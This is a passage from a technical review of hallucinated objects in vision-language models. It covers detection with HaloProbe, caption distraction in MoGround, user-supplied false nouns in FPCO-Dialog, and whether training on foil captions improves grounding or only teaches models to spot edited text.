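If the internal signals give an estimate of 0.4 but the position and repetition give 0.9, the combined estimate is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. Zohrabi and colleagues trained the estimate from internal signals on equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects at each position, so that it would not just reflect the fact that early nouns are usually true.

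HaloProbe marked the objects it rejected, and GPT-5 then removed them from the captions. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs fell from 51.6% to 17.6%, and F1 hardly changed. For Qwen3-VL, CHAIRs fell from 24.8% to 12.2%.

Much of the detector's success came from two clues, a noun's position and whether it was repeated. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs after editing was 17.6% with the full detector, 37.4% without those two clues, and 20.0% without the detailed attention signals. False nouns tend to come late and occur once, so a program can catch many of them from those clues. Its success therefore doesn't establish that the models had internal evidence of their mistakes, and it reveals little about what they took from the image.

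Another of their experiments is better evidence that the models could have written truer captions. The program had each model write five versions of the next 20 tokens, kept the version with the fewest suspected hallucinations, and repeated this until the description was complete. Compared with an ordinary search over several candidates, this lowered CHAIRs from 52.0% to 25.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 25.8% to 15.6% for Qwen3-VL. The method did not change the models' internal workings, so they could already produce the better captions.

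### Adding text that the question doesn't need

In all these tests, the model itself produced the false noun. Text supplied with the image can also mislead a model. *Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this by adding captions to questions about images. Most of the test captions are true but irrelevant to the question, so the results show whether text can distract a model, not whether the model will accept a foil caption as true.

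Each question in MoGround-Base, Zhou and colleagues' main set, has four options. One question is about the colour of a flag on a ship's mast. The flag is pink in the painting, and the caption, which describes a scene from Greek mythology, doesn't mention it. The team used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the questions and then, in a separate pass, to answer them with the image, the caption, or both. They kept a question about the image only if the answer was correct with the image alone and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. About three-quarters of all candidate questions failed these checks. Two people then reviewed 250 of the questions and confirmed that about 97% needed only the intended source.

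The next table shows how seven open models did on the questions about images. A flip is a question that a model answered correctly from the image alone but incorrectly after the caption was added. The last column covers MoGround-Human, a smaller set with human-written captions meant to tempt the reader towards a wrong option.

| Model | Correct with image alone | Flips | Change in accuracy, in points | Flips with tempting captions |
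|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 88% | 3.4% | −1.2 | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% | 5.4% | −2.8 | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82% | 6.4% | −3.1 | 29.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78% | 5.9% | −1.8 | 13.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71% | 9.1% | −3.1 | 30.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 68% | 10.8% | −2.6 | 40.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46% | 13.6% | −1.0 | 55.6% |

Accuracy fell less than the flips suggest because captions also turned some wrong answers into right ones. LLaVA-1.5 lost 128 correct answers and gained 107.

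Averaged over the seven models, true captions flipped 7.8% of correct answers and a meaningless passage of the same length flipped 3.6%, so almost half of the effect may come from adding any text at all. Captions from other images flipped 5.8%, and captions with scrambled word order flipped 5.6%.

One of the tempting captions describes a shop that sells straw hats and lists white, blue, green, beige and black among their colours. The question asks for the colour of the only hat of its kind. The answer is red, the one option the caption doesn't name. The caption can lead a model to a wrong answer by making the other colours more probable, even if the model doesn't treat anything false as true.

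Zhou and colleagues also tested two recent commercial models with these captions. The flip rate was 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, close to the rates of the best open models. There were only 63 such questions, so these rates correspond to five and seven flips.

### Why weaker models change their answers more often

Across models, subjects and sources, Zhou and colleagues found that one line described the flip rate well, with both quantities in percent:

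flip rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy with the needed source alone

They repeated the test with smaller and smaller versions of the images. As each model's accuracy from the image fell, its flip rate rose, and the relationship between the two was much the same across models. Flip rate therefore seems to depend more on how well a model can read the answer from the image than on how many parameters it has.

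Lucky guesses probably explain part of this pattern, because any added text can easily change a guess. With four options, a model that knew 28% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 46%, the same as LLaVA-1.5. About two-fifths of its correct answers would be guesses. By the same calculation, a model that scored 88%, as InternVL3 did, would have guessed about one in twenty of its correct answers.

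The smaller the gap between the probabilities a model gave to the correct option and the next best one, the more likely it was to change its answer when it received the caption. Zhou and colleagues could predict these changes well from this gap before adding any caption.

On a harder set that included school reading tests, four of the seven models were more distracted by an irrelevant image when the answer was in the text than by text when the answer was in the image. Two were clearly more distracted by text, and InternVL3 showed no clear difference.

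### Practice with captions that are false in one detail

Zhou and colleagues used captions resembling foils in their attempt to reduce distraction. Gemini 3 Flash received an image, a question, its options, the correct answer and a true caption. It chose the wrong option that was easiest to confuse with the right one, then wrote a caption of similar length and style that supported the wrong option. It was told to change only the detail in question and keep the rest faithful to the scene. For the painting with the pink flag, such a caption might mention a white flag.

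The program produced these false captions for 1,185 of the 1,252 training questions about images. Human reviewers checked the ordinary questions and captions but not the false captions, so their review doesn't show how often a false caption changed only one detail.

During training, half of the questions about images came with no caption, and the rest came with a true or false caption with equal probability. Questions about text kept both the image and the caption, so that the models wouldn't learn to ignore text. Training changed only a small set of added weights in the language part of each model, and Zhou and colleagues then applied the change at half strength.

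The average flip rate fell by 51% on new questions from MoGround-Base, by 47% with the tempting captions, and by 29% on the harder set, which came from other sources. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only 0.1 points on average. When the models received both the image and the caption, their accuracy rose by 4.4 points on MoGround-Base but only 0.6 points on the harder set, where flips were already rare.

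This doesn't prove that the models learned to check captions against the image. In MoGround-Base, a simple program that saw only the wording of a question could tell almost perfectly whether the answer was in the image or the text. A model could have learned to do the same and ignored captions for certain kinds of question. The improvement on the harder set makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but the image and text questions in that set also differ in wording.

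### When the user keeps using the wrong noun

*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the false noun is part of a question. For each of 1,080 images, the user asks ten questions about the same object. The first three describe the object correctly, and the last seven repeat the same false description, such as "bus" for a train. Other conversations use a false attribute, such as the wrong colour, or a false location.

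A response counts as a correction if it points out the mistake or clearly uses the right description instead. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, labelled the responses and agreed on 97.3% of them. They also agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 360. The measure is:

correction rate = corrected responses to false descriptions ÷ all responses to false descriptions

The table shows this rate over all seven turns for five models, followed by the average for all 20 in the study:

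| Model | Wrong object | Wrong attribute | Wrong location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7% | 73.7% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.4% | 64.5% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.3% | 65.7% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 46.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Average of 20 models | 56% | 41% | 15% |

Models corrected wrong objects most often, but the difference between objects and attributes is uncertain. When Ma and colleagues tried other substitute words on 30 images, models corrected 75.3% of wrong objects and 73.1% of wrong attributes. Locations still had the lowest rate, at 58.6%.

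High correction rates are good evidence of grounding because the models objected to correct descriptions in only about 1% of responses during the first three turns. A model that corrects "bus" to "train" 90% of the time and almost never objects to a correct noun must be using the image or its earlier answers about it.

Low correction rates are much harder to interpret. When asked about the "bus on the tracks", GPT-5.4 replied that it appeared to be at a station platform. Another question called a pickup truck a "sedan" and asked which way it was facing. GPT-5.4 answered "Toward the left." Qwen3.6-Plus gave the same direction but added that the vehicle was a pickup truck. GPT-5.4 evidently used the image to find the direction, but its answer doesn't show whether it detected the wrong noun.

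GPT-5 corrected wrong objects far less often than the older GPT-4.1, and a failure to recognise them seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. GPT-5 may have been more likely to go along with the user's wording. Another possible cause is the limit Ma and colleagues set on the length of each response. If it included the tokens that GPT-5 uses for reasoning before it answers, some replies may have been empty or incomplete, and the program would have counted them as failures to correct.

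For ten of the 20 models, the correction rate fell by more than five percentage points between the first false description and the last. Failure to recognise the object can't fully explain the drop, because these models had corrected more of the same mistakes earlier. But their input also included their earlier replies, so they may have left out a correction they had already given, just as a person may not point out seven times that a "bus" is a train.

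### Telling an ignored image from a trusted user

A model may follow false text because it didn't recognise the object, because it gave the text more weight than what it had recognised, or because it treated the user's wording as good enough. To tell these causes apart, the tester also needs to know how the model answers without the false text.

MoGround makes this comparison, because it counts a flip only when the model answers correctly from the image alone. So, apart from lucky guesses, the model could use the image in the cases where it flipped. Trust in the user is also an unlikely cause, because the captions don't claim that the wrong answer is right. When Zhou and colleagues told the models that the caption might be irrelevant and that they should judge from the image if the two disagreed, the average flip rate on MoGround-Base rose slightly, from 7.6% to 8.3%. Asking the models to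 reason step by step raised it to 12.0%.

Contrastive decoding did better, reducing the rate to 5.3%. It runs a model with and without the image and pushes uncertain answers in the direction the image changed them. This resembles dividing out the language prior, and its success suggests that the text was outweighing image information the model still had.

FPCO-Dialog has no such comparison for its false nouns. A tester could add one by showing each image in a new conversation and asking whether the vehicle is a bus or a train. If a model answers "train" there but accepts "bus" in the dialogue, it recognised the object. The tester could then repeat the dialogue with an instruction to point out any mistakes, which would help show whether the model had been accommodating the user. If its correction rate stayed low, it is more likely that the user's words had outweighed the image.

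## Does training on false captions make models use the image more?

Models that overlook false nouns can be trained on captions that contain them. They usually then reject more false captions, but they may have learned to do so from the wording instead of the photograph. Most of the evidence also comes from models that score captions rather than write them.

### How a false caption changes a model

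During training, a program compares the model's score for the true caption with its score for a false one. It then adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. Two common choices are:

margin loss = max(0, margin + score of false caption − score of true caption)

softmax loss = −log [e^(score of true caption) ÷ (e^(score of true caption) + e^(score of false caption))]

The margin loss reaches zero once the true caption leads by the chosen margin. The softmax loss keeps shrinking as the lead grows.

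In this example, the true caption for the photograph of cyclists approaching a bird scores 5.0. The table uses invented scores and a margin of 1 to compare the foil caption about a dog with a random caption about a plate of pasta. The last column shows how strongly the softmax loss pushes the scores of the true and false captions apart.

| False caption | Score | Margin loss | Softmax loss | Push |
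|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists approaching a dog | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| A plate of pasta | −1.0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

If one training step moved each score by exactly the push, the true caption's score would rise to 5.38, the foil's would fall to 4.12, and the softmax loss would drop from 0.47 to 0.25. In practice, the program adjusts the network's weights, which moves the scores indirectly but in the same direction.

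Training on the foil changes the model about 150 times as much as training on the random caption, because the model can already reject the random caption without knowing whether the animal is a bird. The photograph has cyclists and no food. The foil differs from the true caption by only one noun, so the model can reduce the loss only through that noun and its effect on the sentence.

### Why ordinary training can leave the two captions alike

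CLIP's ordinary training compares each image with the captions of other images in the same batch, and most of those captions are easy to reject. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason why this may not be enough in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*. They assume that an image and its caption arise from the same hidden content, and that training has found the best possible match between them.

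Under these assumptions, they prove that more than one text network can reach the lowest possible training loss. One such network distinguishes a caption from its edited versions, while another gives some edited versions exactly the same position as the original. Since both have the same loss, minimizing it does not favor the better network. The proofs cover edits that swap, replace or add part of a caption.

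The result shows only that such a failure is possible. It also applies less closely to false nouns than to other edits. Chen and colleagues' example of a replacement uses "a horse on the grass" and its true paraphrase "the grass under a horse". A network that gives these the same position might also give that position to "the grass on a horse". When an edit changes a bird to a dog, the original caption usually has no true paraphrase containing "dog".

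### Fewer mistakes on foils, but worse retrieval

Shi and colleagues started from VSE++, a 2017 model similar in kind to CLIP. Each true caption had about 1,000 candidate false captions. At each training step, they drew eight of these and applied the margin loss to whichever scored highest. They then tested how often the model ranked one of a photograph's five true captions first. The model chose from 5,000 captions, and a harder version of the test added 20 noun foils for each true caption.

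| Training | Without foils | With noun foils | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSE++ | 55.7% | 45.7% | 10.0 |
| With noun foils | 50.7% | 49.2% | 1.5 |
| With number foils | 53.3% | 51.0% | 2.3 |

After training on noun foils, the model lost much less accuracy when the test included such foils, but its ordinary retrieval was five points worse. Its net gain on the test with foils was 3.5 points, but the average position of its best-ranked true caption was no better, at 5.7 compared with 5.5 for VSE++.

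The model trained on false numbers did better on noun foils than the model trained on them. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because changing a number often changes the noun's ending too. The model may also have learned to recognise edited captions in general.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because one set of figures can't be right. When Shi and colleagues added more false captions to the list, the average rank of the best true caption improved from 5.7 to 4.9 for a model trained on false relations. Adding false captions can only leave a true caption's rank unchanged or make it worse.

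The image features stayed fixed throughout training, so the model could not have learned to extract new ones. It could have learned to use the existing features better, or to recognise false captions from the text.

Two further tests weakly suggest that training on false captions helps models use the features better. Shi and colleagues took the word representations from each model and trained a new network to rank nouns by whether they named something in a photograph. Average precision was 61.1% with representations from VSE++, 62.8% with those from the model trained on noun foils, and 58.7% with those learned from text alone. In the other test, a network used the image and the remaining words to fill a gap in a caption. It ranked the right noun first 25.0% of the time with VSE++'s representations and 27.3% with those from the model trained on all types of foil.

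### Pointing to the object in the picture

Gupta and colleagues provide more direct evidence of grounding, because their model had to identify the part of the photograph each phrase described. An object detector first proposed up to 30 regions. For each word in a caption, the model gave every region a weight, combined the regions according to those weights, and scored how well the result matched the word. The training data did not specify which region was correct.

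The training used a softmax loss with one true noun and 25 substitutes. If "donut" was the true noun, "cookie" might be one of the substitutes. Giving most of the weight to the region with the donut helps the model score "donut" above "cookie". A separate loss made the model match each word to the right photograph.

They trained the model on COCO and tested it on captions for 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K. An answer counted as correct if the centre of the chosen region fell inside the box that people had drawn for the phrase.

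| False captions used in training | Correct locations |
|---|---|
| None | 66.89% |
| Random captions of other photographs | 66.92% |
| One plausible noun changed | 74.91% |
| The same, without likely synonyms and broader terms | 76.74% |

Training on random captions barely improved accuracy. Gupta and colleagues explain that such captions usually describe a different scene, so they are too easy to reject. Training on captions with one noun changed improved accuracy by eight points, and removing substitute nouns that were probably true of the image added nearly two more.

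A model that had only learned what edited captions look like would be no better at locating the donut, so the improvement is good evidence that the training strengthened the link between nouns and parts of the image. But the detector had already learned to recognise objects from labelled images, and the training only taught the model to connect the detector's output with words.

As Gupta and colleagues trained their model, the loss for matching words to photographs mostly kept improving, but accuracy at locating objects peaked and then fell. So they had to use photographs with labelled boxes to decide when to stop training.

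### When a false detail raises the score

Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested CLIP with a different kind of false caption. They compared a short true description with a "half-truth", their term for the same description with one false detail added. If the photograph shows a dog but no skateboard, CLIP should score "a dog" higher than "a dog on a skateboard".

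The researchers built the test by having the language model Qwen3-8B split COCO captions into entities, such as "brown horse", and relations, such as "horse near barn". The model then changed one part of each, for example to make "white horse" or "horse inside barn". Two larger models screened the false versions, and the researchers checked the remaining items against the photographs by hand, leaving 509 comparisons.

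CLIP preferred the true description in 34.0% of these cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. Kargi and colleagues attribute this to training on whole captions, where a caption can score high by roughly matching the scene even if part of it is false.

Their remedy, CS-CLIP, continues CLIP's training on COCO and adds a loss for the units. The image must score higher with the correct unit than with its foil and with units from other images in the batch:

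unit loss = −log [e^(s(correct)/τ) ÷ (e^(s(correct)/τ) + e^(s(foil)/τ) + sum of e^(s(other)/τ))]

Here s is the similarity to the image, and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences count. The full loss is the usual loss for whole captions, which here includes shuffled captions as false ones, plus half the unit loss. The program also averages in a version of the unit loss that compares one correct unit with several images and contains no foils.

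The next table shows how often each model preferred the short true description.

| Further training on COCO | False entity added | False relation added | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 40.2% | 27.8% | 34.0% |
| True captions only | 62.6% | 25.1% | 43.8% |
| With shuffled captions (NegCLIP) | 62.2% | 45.5% | 53.8% |
| With shuffled captions and entity foils | 75.6% | 40.8% | 58.2% |
| With shuffled captions and relation foils (CS-CLIP) | 73.6% | 79.2% | 76.4% |

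Training on COCO's true captions, without any foils, was enough for about two-thirds of CS-CLIP's improvement over CLIP on false entities. Foils mattered much more for relations, and training on entity foils left the model below chance on relations. Splitting the captions into units wasn't essential. When Kargi and colleagues put entity and relation foils into whole captions instead, accuracy was 66.5% for entities and 82.7% for relations.

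No human checked the training foils. A vision-language model judged 24.6% of a sample of 1,000 to be true of their photographs, although its judgements agreed only moderately with people's. Training therefore probably penalised some correct descriptions.

Half-truth accuracy has a serious weakness as a measure of grounding, because the true description is always the shorter one. A program that always chose the shorter text would score 100% without an image. Kargi and colleagues therefore also added a true detail to the same description, and counted a success only if the scores came in this order:

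true detail added > short description > false detail added

A random ordering would succeed one time in six, or 16.7%. CLIP scored 18.9% and CS-CLIP 58.2%, so CS-CLIP's improvement can't come only from a preference for short text. FSC-CLIP, another model trained on false captions, dropped from 61.3% on the simpler measure to 24.2% on this one. In most of the cases where it rejected the false detail, it did not also prefer the true detail.

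### Learning what an edited caption looks like

FSC-CLIP's result fits a broader objection to ordinary foil training. Every edited caption in that training is false, so a model can reduce its loss by giving low scores to anything that looks edited. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) reports that models trained on false captions gave low scores to edited captions whether or not the edit had changed the meaning. For example, such a model might lower the score when "bike" replaced "bicycle", even though the caption was still true. Training on swapped words also led to low scores for captions with replaced words, and vice versa, so a model that does well on a new type of edit may still have this problem.

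The losses for NegCLIP and CS-CLIP allow this shortcut because they use foils only as wrong captions, never as the right caption for another image. If the lists of numbers that represent images all have something in common, the text network can move the foils' lists away from that shared part and lower their scores for every image at once.

Chen and colleagues report a measurement that supports the same conclusion, although they interpret it differently. They compared the text features of true captions from SugarCrepe with those of captions with something replaced. Their measure of the difference was 0.98 without training on false captions and 1.86 with it. By its usual definition, the measure runs from 0 to 2, and these values mean that a classifier could tell the two groups apart with about 75% and 97% accuracy.

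They take the change as a sign that ordinary training had produced the insensitive text network their theory allows. But the classifier separates true captions from false ones without using the image. It should not do this so well if the text network had only learned to represent nouns more precisely, because a noun that is false in one caption is true in others. The training seems to have made the text network better at marking captions as false before they are compared with a photograph.

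Three kinds of test can help distinguish this shortcut from better grounding:

- **New substitution rules.** A model that recognises the habits of one foil generator should do worse with another. CS-CLIP scored 67.2% on half-truths written by a different language model, against CLIP's 28.6%. Both generators worked in the same pipeline, however, so this changed the writer more than the rule. Shi and colleagues' tests across types of foil changed the rule itself.
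- **Text-only baselines.** Neither Shi and colleagues nor Kargi and colleagues report one for their trained models. Gupta and colleagues don't either, but their pointing test depends on it much less.
- **Changed images.** If each caption is true of one image and false of another, a low score for edited text helps with one image and hurts with the other. Kargi and colleagues included seven benchmarks of this kind.

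The results also cover several models from other groups. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) describes DeGLA, a model trained with 2.07 million false captions. A language model wrote them, five for each COCO caption. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes CLIC, which was designed to make the shortcut less useful. Its training joins two images and their captions, then swaps a word between the captions to make a false one, so the false caption contains the same words as a true one. Each joined image also has four true captions, which give the model examples of different wordings that are still correct.

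In the table, SugarCrepe changes only the caption, and SugarCrepe++ adds a true caption in different words. The last two columns are averages over the seven benchmarks with changed images.

| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | Changed images: choose the caption | Changed images: choose the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.8% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 38.6% |
| NegCLIP | 82.5% | 62.7% | 43.0% | 38.5% |
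| CE-CLIP | 85.9% | 55.6% | 39.5% | 38.4% |
| DeGLA | 89.2% | 62.8% | 41.4% | 38.4% |
| FSC-CLIP | 85.2% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 40.0% |
| CLIC | 81.8% | 70.3% | 43.3% | 36.8% |
| CS-CLIP | 82.2% | 67.4% | 45.4% | 39.8% |

All six trained models beat CLIP on SugarCrepe, by 5 to 12 points. When the images were changed, only FSC-CLIP and CS-CLIP improved on CLIP, and by no more than 1.5 points. CE-CLIP, an earlier model trained on edited COCO captions, gained 9 points on SugarCrepe but did worse than CLIP when the test included true rewordings. CLIC gained the most on that test, as expected from its design, but did not improve when the images were changed.

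Foils may explain little of CS-CLIP's small gain in choosing the image. A model trained the same way on only true COCO captions reached 39.4%, 0.4 points below CS-CLIP, whose score is from its best run.

The contrast between the columns probably overstates the role of wording. SugarCrepe uses COCO photographs, which are familiar to most of these models, while the other benchmarks include harder distinctions such as size and position. One of those other benchmarks changes objects in COCO captions and provides matching images. On it, CS-CLIP made both choices correctly in 65.1% of groups, compared with 60.4% for CLIP and 61.6% for NegCLIP. So the improvement for nouns may be real, but it is much smaller than the half-truth results suggest.

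CS-CLIP was also slightly worse than CLIP at naming the main object in an image. Its average accuracy on seven classification tests was 59.9%, compared with 63.6% for CLIP, but training on true COCO captions alone also lowered accuracy, to 62.0%. CS-CLIP was better than CLIP at ordinary retrieval, but training without foils gave almost exactly the same improvement.

### What this means for models that write captions

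Shi, Gupta, Kargi and their colleagues trained models to match images with text. The closest study of a model that writes text is by Zhou and colleagues, who trained it with captions that were false in one detail but tested it on multiple-choice questions instead of captioning. So these results can't show how often a captioning model would write a false noun after similar training.

Captioning models may also have less to gain from training on false captions, because their ordinary training already contrasts the right noun with every other word, without anyone having to write foils. When the next word should be "bird", the softmax loss raises the probability of "bird" and lowers the rest, pushing hardest against the most probable wrong words. If "dog" has a probability of 0.3 and "pasta" 0.0001, the push against "dog" is 3,000 times as strong.

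Ordinary training doesn't cover the words after a false noun, because the model practises on true captions. It seldom has to judge how well "on a beach" continues a sentence that has already named the wrong animal. A loss on whole captions would cover those words, for example by requiring:

log P(true caption | image) − log P(foil caption | image) > margin

But a captioning model could meet this requirement by making the foil less probable for every image. Applying the margin to PMI, the change in a caption's log-probability due to the image, would prevent this. Lowering the foil's probability by the same factor with and without the image would leave its PMI unchanged, so the model would have to respond to the image to reduce the loss.
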